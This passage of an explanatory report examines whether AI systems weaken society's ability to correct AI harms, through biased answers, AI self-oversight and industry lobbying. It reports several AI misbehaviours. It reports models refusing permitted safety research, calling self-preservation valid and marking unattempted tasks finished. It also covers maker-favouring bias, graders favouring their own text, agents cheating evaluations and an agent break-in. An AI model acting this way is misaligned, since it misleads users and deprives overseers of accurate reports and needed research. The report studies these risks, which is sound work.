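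Whether this change in opinion is bad depends on its direction. Hewitt and colleagues compared it with the results of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts with competing views and discusses the issues in small groups. For the chatbot questions, they used a 2023 forum with 393 American participants. Across the proposals, AI conversations tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the forum had, and the control group showed no such pattern. This is fairly reassuring, because there would be no reason to expect such a match if the model's answers were subtly biased toward the AI industry.

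Unlike the deliberative polls, the AI conversations didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. The questions were also about how chatbots should behave, not whether they are harming anyone. A model's answers could match citizens' views on whether chatbots should cite their sources and still mislead a parent who asked whether a companion app was safe for a teenager. To test that, researchers would have to give people good evidence of a specific AI harm, let some of them discuss it with the product involved, and measure who still believed the evidence.

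### What models say about AI and its makers

Three studies have looked for bias in models' answers. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested whether models favor AI as a field in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave 11 models 100 requests for a ranked list of five recommendations on what to study, which career to choose, what to invest in or what company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually ranked first when it did. They treat this only as evidence that AI is prominent in the answers, because no one knows how often it should appear.

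Researchers had 11 AI models estimate the pay for 1,002 AI jobs and 1,002 closely matched jobs outside AI, then compared the estimates with official American wage records. On average, the models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others, and all 11 overestimated AI pay more. For 495 of the matched pairs, the researchers then changed only the job title. An AI title raised the predicted salary by 10.2%, but the AI jobs in those pairs actually paid only 2.7% more, so the title pushed predictions about 7% higher than the real pay difference would justify.

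These results don't concern safety, and a model could overrate AI as a career while being honest about AI's dangers. Such advice might still indirectly affect society's capacity to correct AI harms. Someone who has trained for an AI career or bought AI shares on a model's advice has a personal reason to hope that alarming findings about AI are wrong.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether AI models discuss their own maker more favorably than other companies. They asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompts, and scored how favorable each answer was. They found strong evidence of favoritism in models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, and none in models from Alibaba, Meta and Google.

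Finke and Casper's measure runs from −1 to 1, with 1 meaning that a model is entirely favorable to its own company and entirely unfavorable to the others on every story. xAI's models scored 0.15. This is small relative to the scale, but the researchers note that a model scoring near 1 would be too obviously biased for people to use.

In one example, Finke and Casper gave a DeepSeek model an article about OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data, and asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model answered no, calling the allegation an unsubstantiated claim by a competitor and adding that OpenAI itself faced lawsuits over copyrighted data. Finke and Casper chose this example because it was unusually favorable. The answer is also reasonable, so a user would have no particular cause to suspect bias, which becomes visible only when someone compares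 thousands of answers.

The third study, *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), looked for bias in questions where the company's identity should make little or no difference. In one test, a user mentions that they may invest in a particular AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. The researchers compared the answers for six companies. Anthropic's Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

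A model might have thought the user wanted to know about that company's prospects in particular, so Betley and colleagues tried another question. This one was about whether the current kind of AI model would lead to human-level AI, and the company's name appeared only as a tag on a quoted tweet. The results were similar.

They also had a user ask for research papers to help decide between an interesting job at one AI company and a better-paid, duller job at another. Claude models described the research as more favorable to moving when the offer came from Anthropic. For example, Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can make a dull job more interesting in 50% of its answers when Anthropic was making the offer, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of that paper were also more favorable to moving when the offer came from Anthropic, scoring 60 on a 100-point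 scale compared with 53. Most of the models warned of a possible bias in fewer than 1% of answers, but Fable 5 mentioned a conflict of interest in 55% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic.

These results don't rank the companies. Betley and colleagues developed their tests mainly on Claude models, so the tests are more likely to find faults in Claude than in other models. OpenAI's models were partial in Finke and Casper's study but neutral on these questions, perhaps because discussing a scandal about one's maker is a different task from estimating a probability when the question mentions the maker. A model that is fair on one question about its maker may therefore not be fair on another.

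Nobody knows why the bias exists. Finke and Casper consider that developers may have added it deliberately, that it may be a side effect of other training choices, or that the models may have developed it independently of what their developers wanted. Only the first would resemble manufactured doubt, which is deliberate. A side effect could mislead just as many people, but a company could fix it without admitting to fraud and might want to do so.

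Users need different precautions against the two kinds of bias. Someone who suspects that Grok is biased in xAI's favor can ask a model from a competitor, which has no reason to protect xAI. The cigarette companies had to agree to keep quiet about one another's products, and AI companies' models have so far shown no sign of a similar agreement. But all 11 models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested overrated AI's rewards, so asking a second model about AI in general may only confirm the first one's mistake.

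### Belief offloading

People may absorb these leanings without ever deciding to trust a chatbot on the subject. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) uses the term "belief offloading" for when someone lets an AI system form or maintain a belief for them. This goes beyond looking up a phone number, because a belief guides what a person does and what else they conclude.

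They set out three conditions. The person must adopt the belief at least partly because of what the AI wrote. They must then reason from it or act on it. The belief must also last and guide them in other situations. The conditions can hold to different degrees, and the person may feel throughout that they made up their own mind.

Guingrich and colleagues use a model from psychology in which a person's beliefs form a network, connected to the evidence they know and to what they think other people expect. A change to one belief affects closely connected beliefs more than distant ones, so changing a central belief can shift many others.

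Suppose a father asks a chatbot whether companion apps are bad for teenagers and reads that most of the concern is exaggerated. He lets his daughter use one. When a newspaper reports a study linking the apps to self-harm, he assumes the researchers are exaggerating too. When his state proposes an age limit, he opposes it, and when his daughter becomes withdrawn, he looks for the cause at school. The chatbot never mentioned the study, the law or his daughter, but his belief about the apps has made him less likely to notice the harm, accept the research or support a remedy, which are three separate steps in correcting a harm.

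People have always taken beliefs from newspapers, doctors and friends, but Guingrich and colleagues give two reasons why AI is different. The first is that a friend usually passes on a belief that somebody already holds, whereas an AI system may put together a view that the user would not have reached alone. This distinction seems weak, since a good journalist does the same. The second, stronger reason is that most users talk to one of a few models, so an update to one of them could push a very large number of people in the same direction at once, while the errors of millions of friends would partly cancel out.

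The paper makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how common belief offloading is. The persuasion experiments suggest that a single conversation rarely meets the third condition, because most of its effect fades within months. Beliefs that people act on might last longer, since acting on a belief tends to strengthen it, but an experiment that only records opinions wouldn't detect this.

### When AI corrects false beliefs

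The same ability to supply many relevant facts quickly also lets AI correct false beliefs. In an experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, published in *Science* in 2024, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI model. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. People are notoriously hard to argue out of conspiracy theories, so AI might also help the public accept an unwelcome finding about a product. A later paper by Costello and colleagues found that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories, so the benefit depends on what the model is used for.

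People's trust in an AI also affects how well it can correct their beliefs. In an experiment with 2,144 Americans who each held a misconception about economic policy, a short message saying that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28% less effective at correcting them. An AI system could give an accurate account of an AI harm and fail to convince many supporters of one party because a politician had called the system partisan.

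Some warnings protect people from being misled by chatbots. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that people read before the conversation began. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which 1,500 people in Britain talked to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy. Only the notice attached to the chatbot differed. People were less persuaded when the notice disclosed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Merely labeling a message as AI-generated doesn't have this effect (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*). People apparently become more careful when they learn that the speaker is trying to persuade them, but not when they learn only that it is a machine.

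A law could require a lobbying campaign to disclose that its chatbot is meant to persuade. Such a notice would be much harder to write for a general assistant that slightly favors the company that made it, because the bias may be unintentional and the company may not know about it.

### What the polls show

Americans have become more concerned about AI since 2021, even as they have used it more. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021, before ChatGPT, to 52% in 2023. It then stayed about level, at 50% in 2025, while chatbot use spread. If AI were already preventing the public from seeing its harms, one would expect concern to have fallen as use grew.

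Polls like this can't show what people would have thought without AI. Perhaps concern would have reached 60% if fewer people had been asking chatbots about it. People can also be concerned about AI without believing a particular finding. A voter worried about losing a job to AI may know nothing about sycophancy, and general unease gives legislators little guidance on what to prohibit. Smokers who called cigarettes "coffin nails" in the early 1950s were uneasy too, but the law changed after the public accepted a specific claim about lung cancer.

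It is also unclear how many people care enough to vote on the issue. Exit polls at the American midterm elections on 3 November 2026 could help answer this if they ask voters whether AI affected their choice.

### A product that answers questions about itself

A chatbot can answer users' questions about its own safety in the middle of a conversation about something else. Because each conversation is private and the wording may differ every time, no outsider sees everything the chatbot has told the public. Smokers, by contrast, heard about the danger of cigarettes from doctors, newspapers and friends, and the tobacco companies had to reply in public advertisements, which scientists who knew the claims were wrong could also read.

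Unlike a cigarette, a chatbot can tell people the truth about itself, and researchers can question it as often as they like. Finke and Casper gave the same awkward stories to 21 models and published the results, whereas it took decades of lawsuits to reveal how tobacco executives talked about cancer in private.

The evidence is incomplete on the first of the three tests, whether the harm itself causes the loss of capacity. Experiments show that conversations with AI change people's beliefs, and that some models give slanted answers about AI or their makers. No one has shown that these slanted answers give people false beliefs about AI. If they do, the product would clearly be damaging society's ability to correct it, because the more people relied on it for information, the fewer would learn what was wrong with it.

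The second test is whether the loss is large enough to stop correction, and it fairly clearly is not. Half of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI, most of the measured persuasion fades within months, and the known biases are modest.

People can still learn about AI from newspapers, scientists, rival models and one another, but some of these sources are becoming less independent of AI. Finke and Casper cite one estimate that 9% of online news articles are at least partly AI-generated, and another that more than 60% of papers in a leading management journal were over 15% AI-generated by early 2026. Someone who distrusts what a chatbot says about AI and turns to a newspaper may sometimes be reading AI-generated text there too.

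## Tests of AI systems that take part in their own oversight

People who check AI for faults have a problem like that newspaper reader's, because they increasingly use AI to do the checking. A developer may need to score millions of answers or watch thousands of AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools), and it could never hire enough people to do all of that. Developers now use AI to grade other models' answers, monitor agents while they work, carry out safety research and measure how fast AI is advancing.

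Letting AI systems take part in their own oversight could speed up correction, since they may find faults that people would miss or find late. It could also go wrong in three ways. A model may grade unfairly even though nobody intended it to. Human reviewers may stop checking what the AI has approved. A misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, may deliberately interfere with the checks.

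### Claude's share of the work, as rated by Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development done by its Claude models. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which comes from the research group Epoch AI. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5.

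Anthropic used Claude to rate how much of the company's AI R&D work Claude had led, based on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

An error in the index would matter outside the company, because a government deciding whether to slow AI development would want to know how much of the work AI already does, and it has few other sources. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, says that this evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases.

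The true figure is lower than 26% if Claude gives itself too much credit in its ratings. If it plays down its own part, the figure is higher and officials have less time than they think. A steady bias would distort the level more than the trend. If Claude always doubled its true share, the real rise would be from less than 0.5% to 13%, which is still at least a 26-fold increase. But the trend would also be unreliable if the bias changed over time, for example because a newer model made the later ratings.

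METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined non-public data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) found that a survey Anthropic had relied on gave little evidence about overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative answer.

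These reviews show that human outsiders can still find errors and disagree with the company in public. But other people can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence might help other developers move faster.

### Graders that favor their own answers

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared AI and human judgments of the same head-to-head contests between models. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and an early version of Claude gave itself one 25% higher. But GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and some judges also favored other companies' models, so the researchers concluded that they had too little data to establish a bias. They found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people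 agreed with one another, which is why developers find AI graders useful.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether AI graders prefer their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4 could tell its own news summaries from those by people and other models with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers trained models to be better or worse at recognizing their own text, the models' preference for it grew or shrank accordingly. Hiding the author's name, a common protection against bias in human examiners, would therefore do little to stop an AI grader from favoring its own work.

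Both experiments used old models and concerned the quality of short texts. Rating how much of a research project Claude led is a different task, so the experiments give a reason to test Anthropic's index for bias but don't show that it is biased. A model's preference for its own work can also be correct, if that work is better. Distinguishing bias from accurate judgment requires comparing the model's ratings with a standard that doesn't come from the same model, such as ratings by people.

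Adding a second AI grader helps only if the two graders make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of faulty answers and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same answers, 10% still get through, and the second grader gives developers more confidence without catching any more faulty answers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that shared training data and methods may make AI systems' errors more alike than those of human researchers.

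### Human reviewers who stop checking

Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. An automated monitor examines every action before an agent carries it out. It analyzed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in all. A second system checks actions agents have already taken and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

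Business Today reports that one or two in every 1,000 transcripts are flagged, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts. People therefore see about one in every one to two million. A person reading transcripts at random would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one example of a problem that occurs in one in 10,000. Reading fifty can be enough only because the automated system chooses them, so if it consistently gives some kind of misbehavior a low priority, no human reviewer will see it.

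No staff could read 50 million transcripts a week, but the same pressure applies to work that people are still supposed to check themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude produces code faster than people can read it. A company in that position can slow down or hire more reviewers, both of which are expensive, or it can let its staff skim or hand the reviewing to AI as well. Reviewers who rarely write code might also lose some of the skill they need, though the evidence for this is mixed.

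Research done by AI may be harder to review than a colleague's. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training AI to produce work that passes review removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they are least likely to catch. The remaining errors may not resemble human mistakes, and some arguments may be too hard for anyone to evaluate. They conclude that even correct findings could be combined into an overconfident judgment that a system is safe. Their argument is about incentives, and they do not measure how often this happens. A company could measure it by planting known errors and publishing how many its reviewers caught.

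### A test for sabotage

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested whether AI models deliberately sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, where it could sabotage the research by doing the job badly on purpose.

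Another AI model ran the simulation. Using an open-source tool called Petri, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the users' messages and made up the results that the assistant's software tools returned. The researchers varied four features of the scenarios:

- The research had a purpose that the assistant might object to, such as reducing a model's tendency to preserve itself, or an ordinary one, such as improving its math.
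- The assistant had to generate training data, summarize experiments or choose a monitor for flagging other models' activity.
- The model under study was either the assistant itself or a different model.
- The assistant worked alone or with a user.

An AI grader flagged a small share of the runs as possible sabotage. People read some of the flagged runs and judged all of those to be false alarms, mainly because the model had given a reasonable justification for a poor choice. Souly and colleagues therefore found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models.

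However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the safety research, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seldom did. Refusals depended mostly on the purpose of the research. The two models that often refused sometimes objected that self-preservation can be valid, that a model should be free to report wrongdoing, or that an AI system shouldn't take part in training itself. When they worked alone, they often marked the task as finished without attempting it, though they occasionally started after a few automatic reminders. Outside the simulation, Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help the researchers format text for the study, saying that it didn't want to assist with research that involved deception or measured harmful capabilities.

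An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage because the researcher knows about it and can do the work another way, but it still influences oversight. If a laboratory relied on one model for most of its research, the studies that the model declined would take longer or might not happen, and these would tend to be studies of how to change the model's behavior.

Souly and colleagues describe their result as only initial evidence. They tested a limited set of tasks, and a model might still sabotage research under some condition they did not try, or only when it was confident that nobody would catch it. The models also had some idea that they were in a test, which makes their good behavior weaker evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. On ordinary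 coding tasks the models could barely tell the simulation from real use, but the sabotage scenarios stood out, largely because the stakes were unusually high.

The case study also does not give the total number of runs, so its result cannot set an upper limit on how often sabotage occurs. If the researchers had seen no sabotage in 300 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, and after 3,000 clean runs it could be as high as about 0.1%. Because the study relied on an AI grader, sabotage subtle enough to escape the grader might never have reached a human reader.

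Newer models may also behave differently from these four, which all date from 2025. OpenAI has reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, meaning that people and automated monitors have a harder time telling what the model is doing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and METR linked the incident to the agents' interest in how the evaluation scored them.

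### AI researchers that reduced ten faults

The best evidence that AI can help correct AI comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a project of Anthropic and its fellows program. In the study, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults in small AI models, including sycophancy, deception and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, write it up before seeing any results, and train the small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model, and the agents shared their results.

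Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the model's original performance and perfect performance. They combined results from three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which penalizes uneven progress. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 90% of the gap on one and 10% on the other would score 30% (the square root of 0.9 × 0.1) rather than the ordinary average of 50%. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at math, general knowledge or following instructions.

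The agents reduced all ten faults. The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants), 82% for deception and 26% for sycophancy, the smallest improvement. Models trained with these methods also outperformed the untrained models on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

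Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. More surprisingly, the agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea.

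In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix the same ten faults in an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, close to the 72% that Anthropic's full training process achieved in the released model. If this result holds more widely, a company that learns of a fault could repair it in days. The GPT-4o episode also lasted days, but OpenAI could end it by restoring an older version, which isn't possible when every version has the same fault.

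However, the study depends heavily on one model, Opus 4.8, which did the research, approved the code and looked for cheating afterwards. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the 39 resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, and none became a reported result. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating but warns that this might not be true of future models. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because fixes can be tested on benchmarks instead of being judged by fallible human reviewers. But AI models grade the answers on some of those benchmarks, so part of the evidence still depends on AI judgment.

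A bigger limitation for society's capacity to correct harms is that somebody has to know about a fault before an agent can work on it. For example, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, so an automated researcher would have had no score to improve. An earlier Anthropic study similarly concluded that the main bottleneck was shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Noticing a harm and deciding how to measure it are early steps in correction, and the later study leaves them to people.

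Safety research could also fall behind even if AI does it well, because AI speeds up other research too. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. For research carried out by AI, the share was 12%. The company calls these figures conservative because it classed work as capability research when it served safety and capability equally.

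### Why tobacco is a poor guide here

Tobacco offers no close counterpart to AI systems that take part in their own oversight. The closest is the industry's research committee, through which the companies paid for studies of their own product. But scientists elsewhere could study smokers without the committee's help, and its staff were people a court could question. A company running 30,000 AI agents has no practical way to monitor them without automated systems. Claude can also apparently help make itself safer, which has no parallel in tobacco research.

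The first of the three tests is whether the harm itself causes the loss of capacity. In principle the link is more direct here than for any other mechanism, because the fault that does the damage could also make the check for it unreliable. For example, a sycophantic model might grade sycophantic answers too generously. Experiments support parts of this, such as the finding that AI graders prefer their own text, but none shows a harmful fault surviving in a product because an AI overseer had the same fault.

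The second test is whether the loss is large enough to stop correction, and the evidence suggests it is not. The four models in the British study did not visibly sabotage research, and Anthropic's agents reduced every fault they worked on. This conclusion is less certain than those about dependence and public belief because AI systems produced much of the evidence.

Other channels for correction remain. Outside evaluators can disagree with a company, a rival's model can grade its model's answers, and victims of an AI system's actions can complain without understanding how it works. Governments have also begun to respond to the incidents of 2026. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees'. That would make oversight less dependent on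 Claude, but the arrangement is voluntary, and companies can usually withdraw such access.

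## The political record of lobbying, election money and regulators

If a company can withdraw an outside evaluator's access at will, only a law can secure that access. Passing and enforcing such laws are the fourth and fifth steps of the correction process, and companies try hard to influence both. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. These figures don't show how much influence the lobbying had, so researchers have looked for signs of it in interviews, news reports, hearings and written comments.

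### Looking for capture in AI policy

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts who had watched the lobbying. The experts included congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, but nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues showed each expert a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The most common answer, given in 15 of the 17 interviews, was agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers discuss. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academics in 10, and control over the information that policymakers receive in 9. Influence through the media and through the industry's high status came up in 7 each.

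Interviews can reveal channels that leave no public record, but agreement among 15 of 17 experts that a channel is in use does not show that it changes policy. Most of these experts did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured. They also suggested 14 different goals for regulation, which makes capture hard to identify, because people who disagree about the public interest will disagree about whether policy has been captured.

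Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common involved companies framing public debate and breaking or stretching laws on subjects such as copyright and privacy. The usual justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. The count depends on what journalists choose to cover, and the researchers say that it doesn't measure how much capture occurs. Their list is also very broad. A company that breaks a copyright law hasn't necessarily captured anyone, since the authorities may be about to sue it.

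Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for industry influence in what senators said. She coded 15 hours of testimony from six Senate subcommittee hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Three ideas recurred: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its spread is inevitable, and that American AI companies serve the nation's values. For example, Sam Altman said at the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caution.

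Some of her other examples are weaker. Leach quotes both Senator Cory Booker and William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia comparing AI to a genie that nobody can put back in its bottle. But Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have taken it from Dally's testimony. The largest estimate of AI's benefits, at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, an academic who had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development. Coding a hearing can show which ideas were common there, but not where senators got them or whether they changed a bill. Leach also did the coding alone and had set out to find ideas of this kind.

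Written comments on proposed rules leave a better record, because US agencies must consider them and usually publish them. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI to find out whether companies use comments for information capture, in which a regulated industry gains control over decisions by supplying more technical material than anyone else can.

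They found little sign of it. Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Many commenters cited their own organization's work, and 38 of them made 55% of these self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

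These results describe what regulators received. Tran and colleagues could not test whether it influenced them, because many of the 40 proceedings have not produced a rule. A business may not need many citations to have influence if the agency already relies on its expertise, or if it can make its case in a private meeting. The study also excluded about three-quarters of the original comments, most of them from individuals, for being shorter than two pages, so it provides little evidence about ordinary citizens. Research on other federal rules is mixed. Some studies found that businesses had disproportionate influence, but a study of 854 rules found that when agencies cited a comment, they made no change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time.

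### Who pays for AI research

Companies can also influence policy through the academics whose advice governments seek. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) checked whether 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had received grants or awards from 14 large technology companies. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received money directly. When they also counted past jobs and funding during graduate study, 125 of 148 (84%) had some financial tie. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 32 of 33 had such a tie.

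Abdalla and Abdalla could not determine whether 118 professors had received direct funding, so the true share could be anywhere from 29%, if none of them had, to 73%, if all of them had. The professors also came from four elite universities, which attract more industry money than most, and a tie could be as slight as an internship many years earlier.

The study also did not test whether funded professors reach different conclusions from unfunded ones. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that industry funding puts pressure on research because professors who need grants will adjust their projects to suit the funder. They don't claim that the companies intend this. Their argument is plausible, and there is some evidence that companies deliberately influence their own scientists, since Google told its researchers to "strike a positive tone", according to leaked documents. But industry money doesn't silence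 everyone. Birhane and colleagues published their attack on the industry at FAccT, which they list among the conferences sponsored by big technology companies.

Access may be a bigger problem than money, because a university that refused all industry funding would still need AI companies' permission to examine the inner workings of many of their systems.

### Waiting for more evidence

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models. He and several of the state's members of Congress had objected that it addressed future risks nobody had yet observed. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demands of this kind can keep the evidence from ever appearing. Their argument has three steps:

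1. Much of the evidence about AI comes from companies, which choose what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report explaining why.
2. Some harms are hard to measure, and others have no precedent, so the existing evidence will understate them.
3. Therefore a government that waits for strong evidence before requiring any disclosure may wait indefinitely, because disclosure is what would produce the evidence.

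They also point out that industries have used the same demand for evidence to gain time. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", though Congress passed its law on cigarette warnings that year anyway. A more recent example is an article that called for science-based AI policy without disclosing that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies.

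An undisclosed interest is a reason to read an argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Thin evidence is a good reason to be cautious about regulating. Dickinson argues that legislators who act early have to guess where a technology is going, and that agencies then find their rules very hard to update. A ban on the wrong thing could last for decades while the harm continued elsewhere. The investor Martin Casado argues more narrowly that new rules should wait until we know what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems.

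Casper and colleagues accept part of this. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it, for example by making them register large models or report serious incidents. They argue that ignorance can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 process rules and similar measures that would produce evidence. When they compared governments in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety.

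This answers Casado better than it answers Dickinson, since a badly designed reporting rule can also become permanent. It still suggests a fair way to judge a company that asks for more evidence before regulation. If the company supports rules that would produce that evidence, the request is probably sincere. If it opposes those rules too, it is helping to prevent the evidence it asks for. Businesses do poorly by this standard in the comments that Tran and colleagues collected, where they cited less evidence than every group except individuals.

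### The 2026 midterms

Two political funding networks spent heavily on the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, according to a report carried by NDTV Profit shortly after the vote. Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, wants light federal regulation, while Public First, funded partly by Anthropic, wants stricter rules.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
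|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (two races uncalled) | 10 |
| Share elected | 85% | 59% |

A group can achieve almost any win rate by choosing its candidates carefully. Many of the candidates backed by the opponents of regulation were running in safe seats and would have won anyway, so the results don't show that these opponents bought more success with less money. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 38 of the 48 candidates had a 97% chance of winning and the other ten had a 45% chance. Without any help from Leading the Future, they could expect to win about 41 seats, which is how many they actually won.

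Public First's record is just as uninformative. If all 17 of its races had been even contests, its candidates would still have had about a 31% chance of winning ten or more. Estimating the money's effect would require comparing these candidates with similar ones whom neither group supported.

The best-known contest doesn't settle the question either. Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million for him, so he should have won if money had decided the race. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate, who lost in a strongly Republican state.

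Even when a group's money helps a candidate win, the candidate may not do what the donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails.

Election money can have an effect even when it wins no seats. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to write an AI bill, and no record of that decision would exist. But the campaign also produced a backlash. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already given Leading the Future $25 million, but he dropped a planned second donation of the same size after employees protested. Two of the politicians entering the House with Public First's help, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel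 of Colorado, wrote their states' AI laws. Wiener also wrote the bill that Newsom vetoed.

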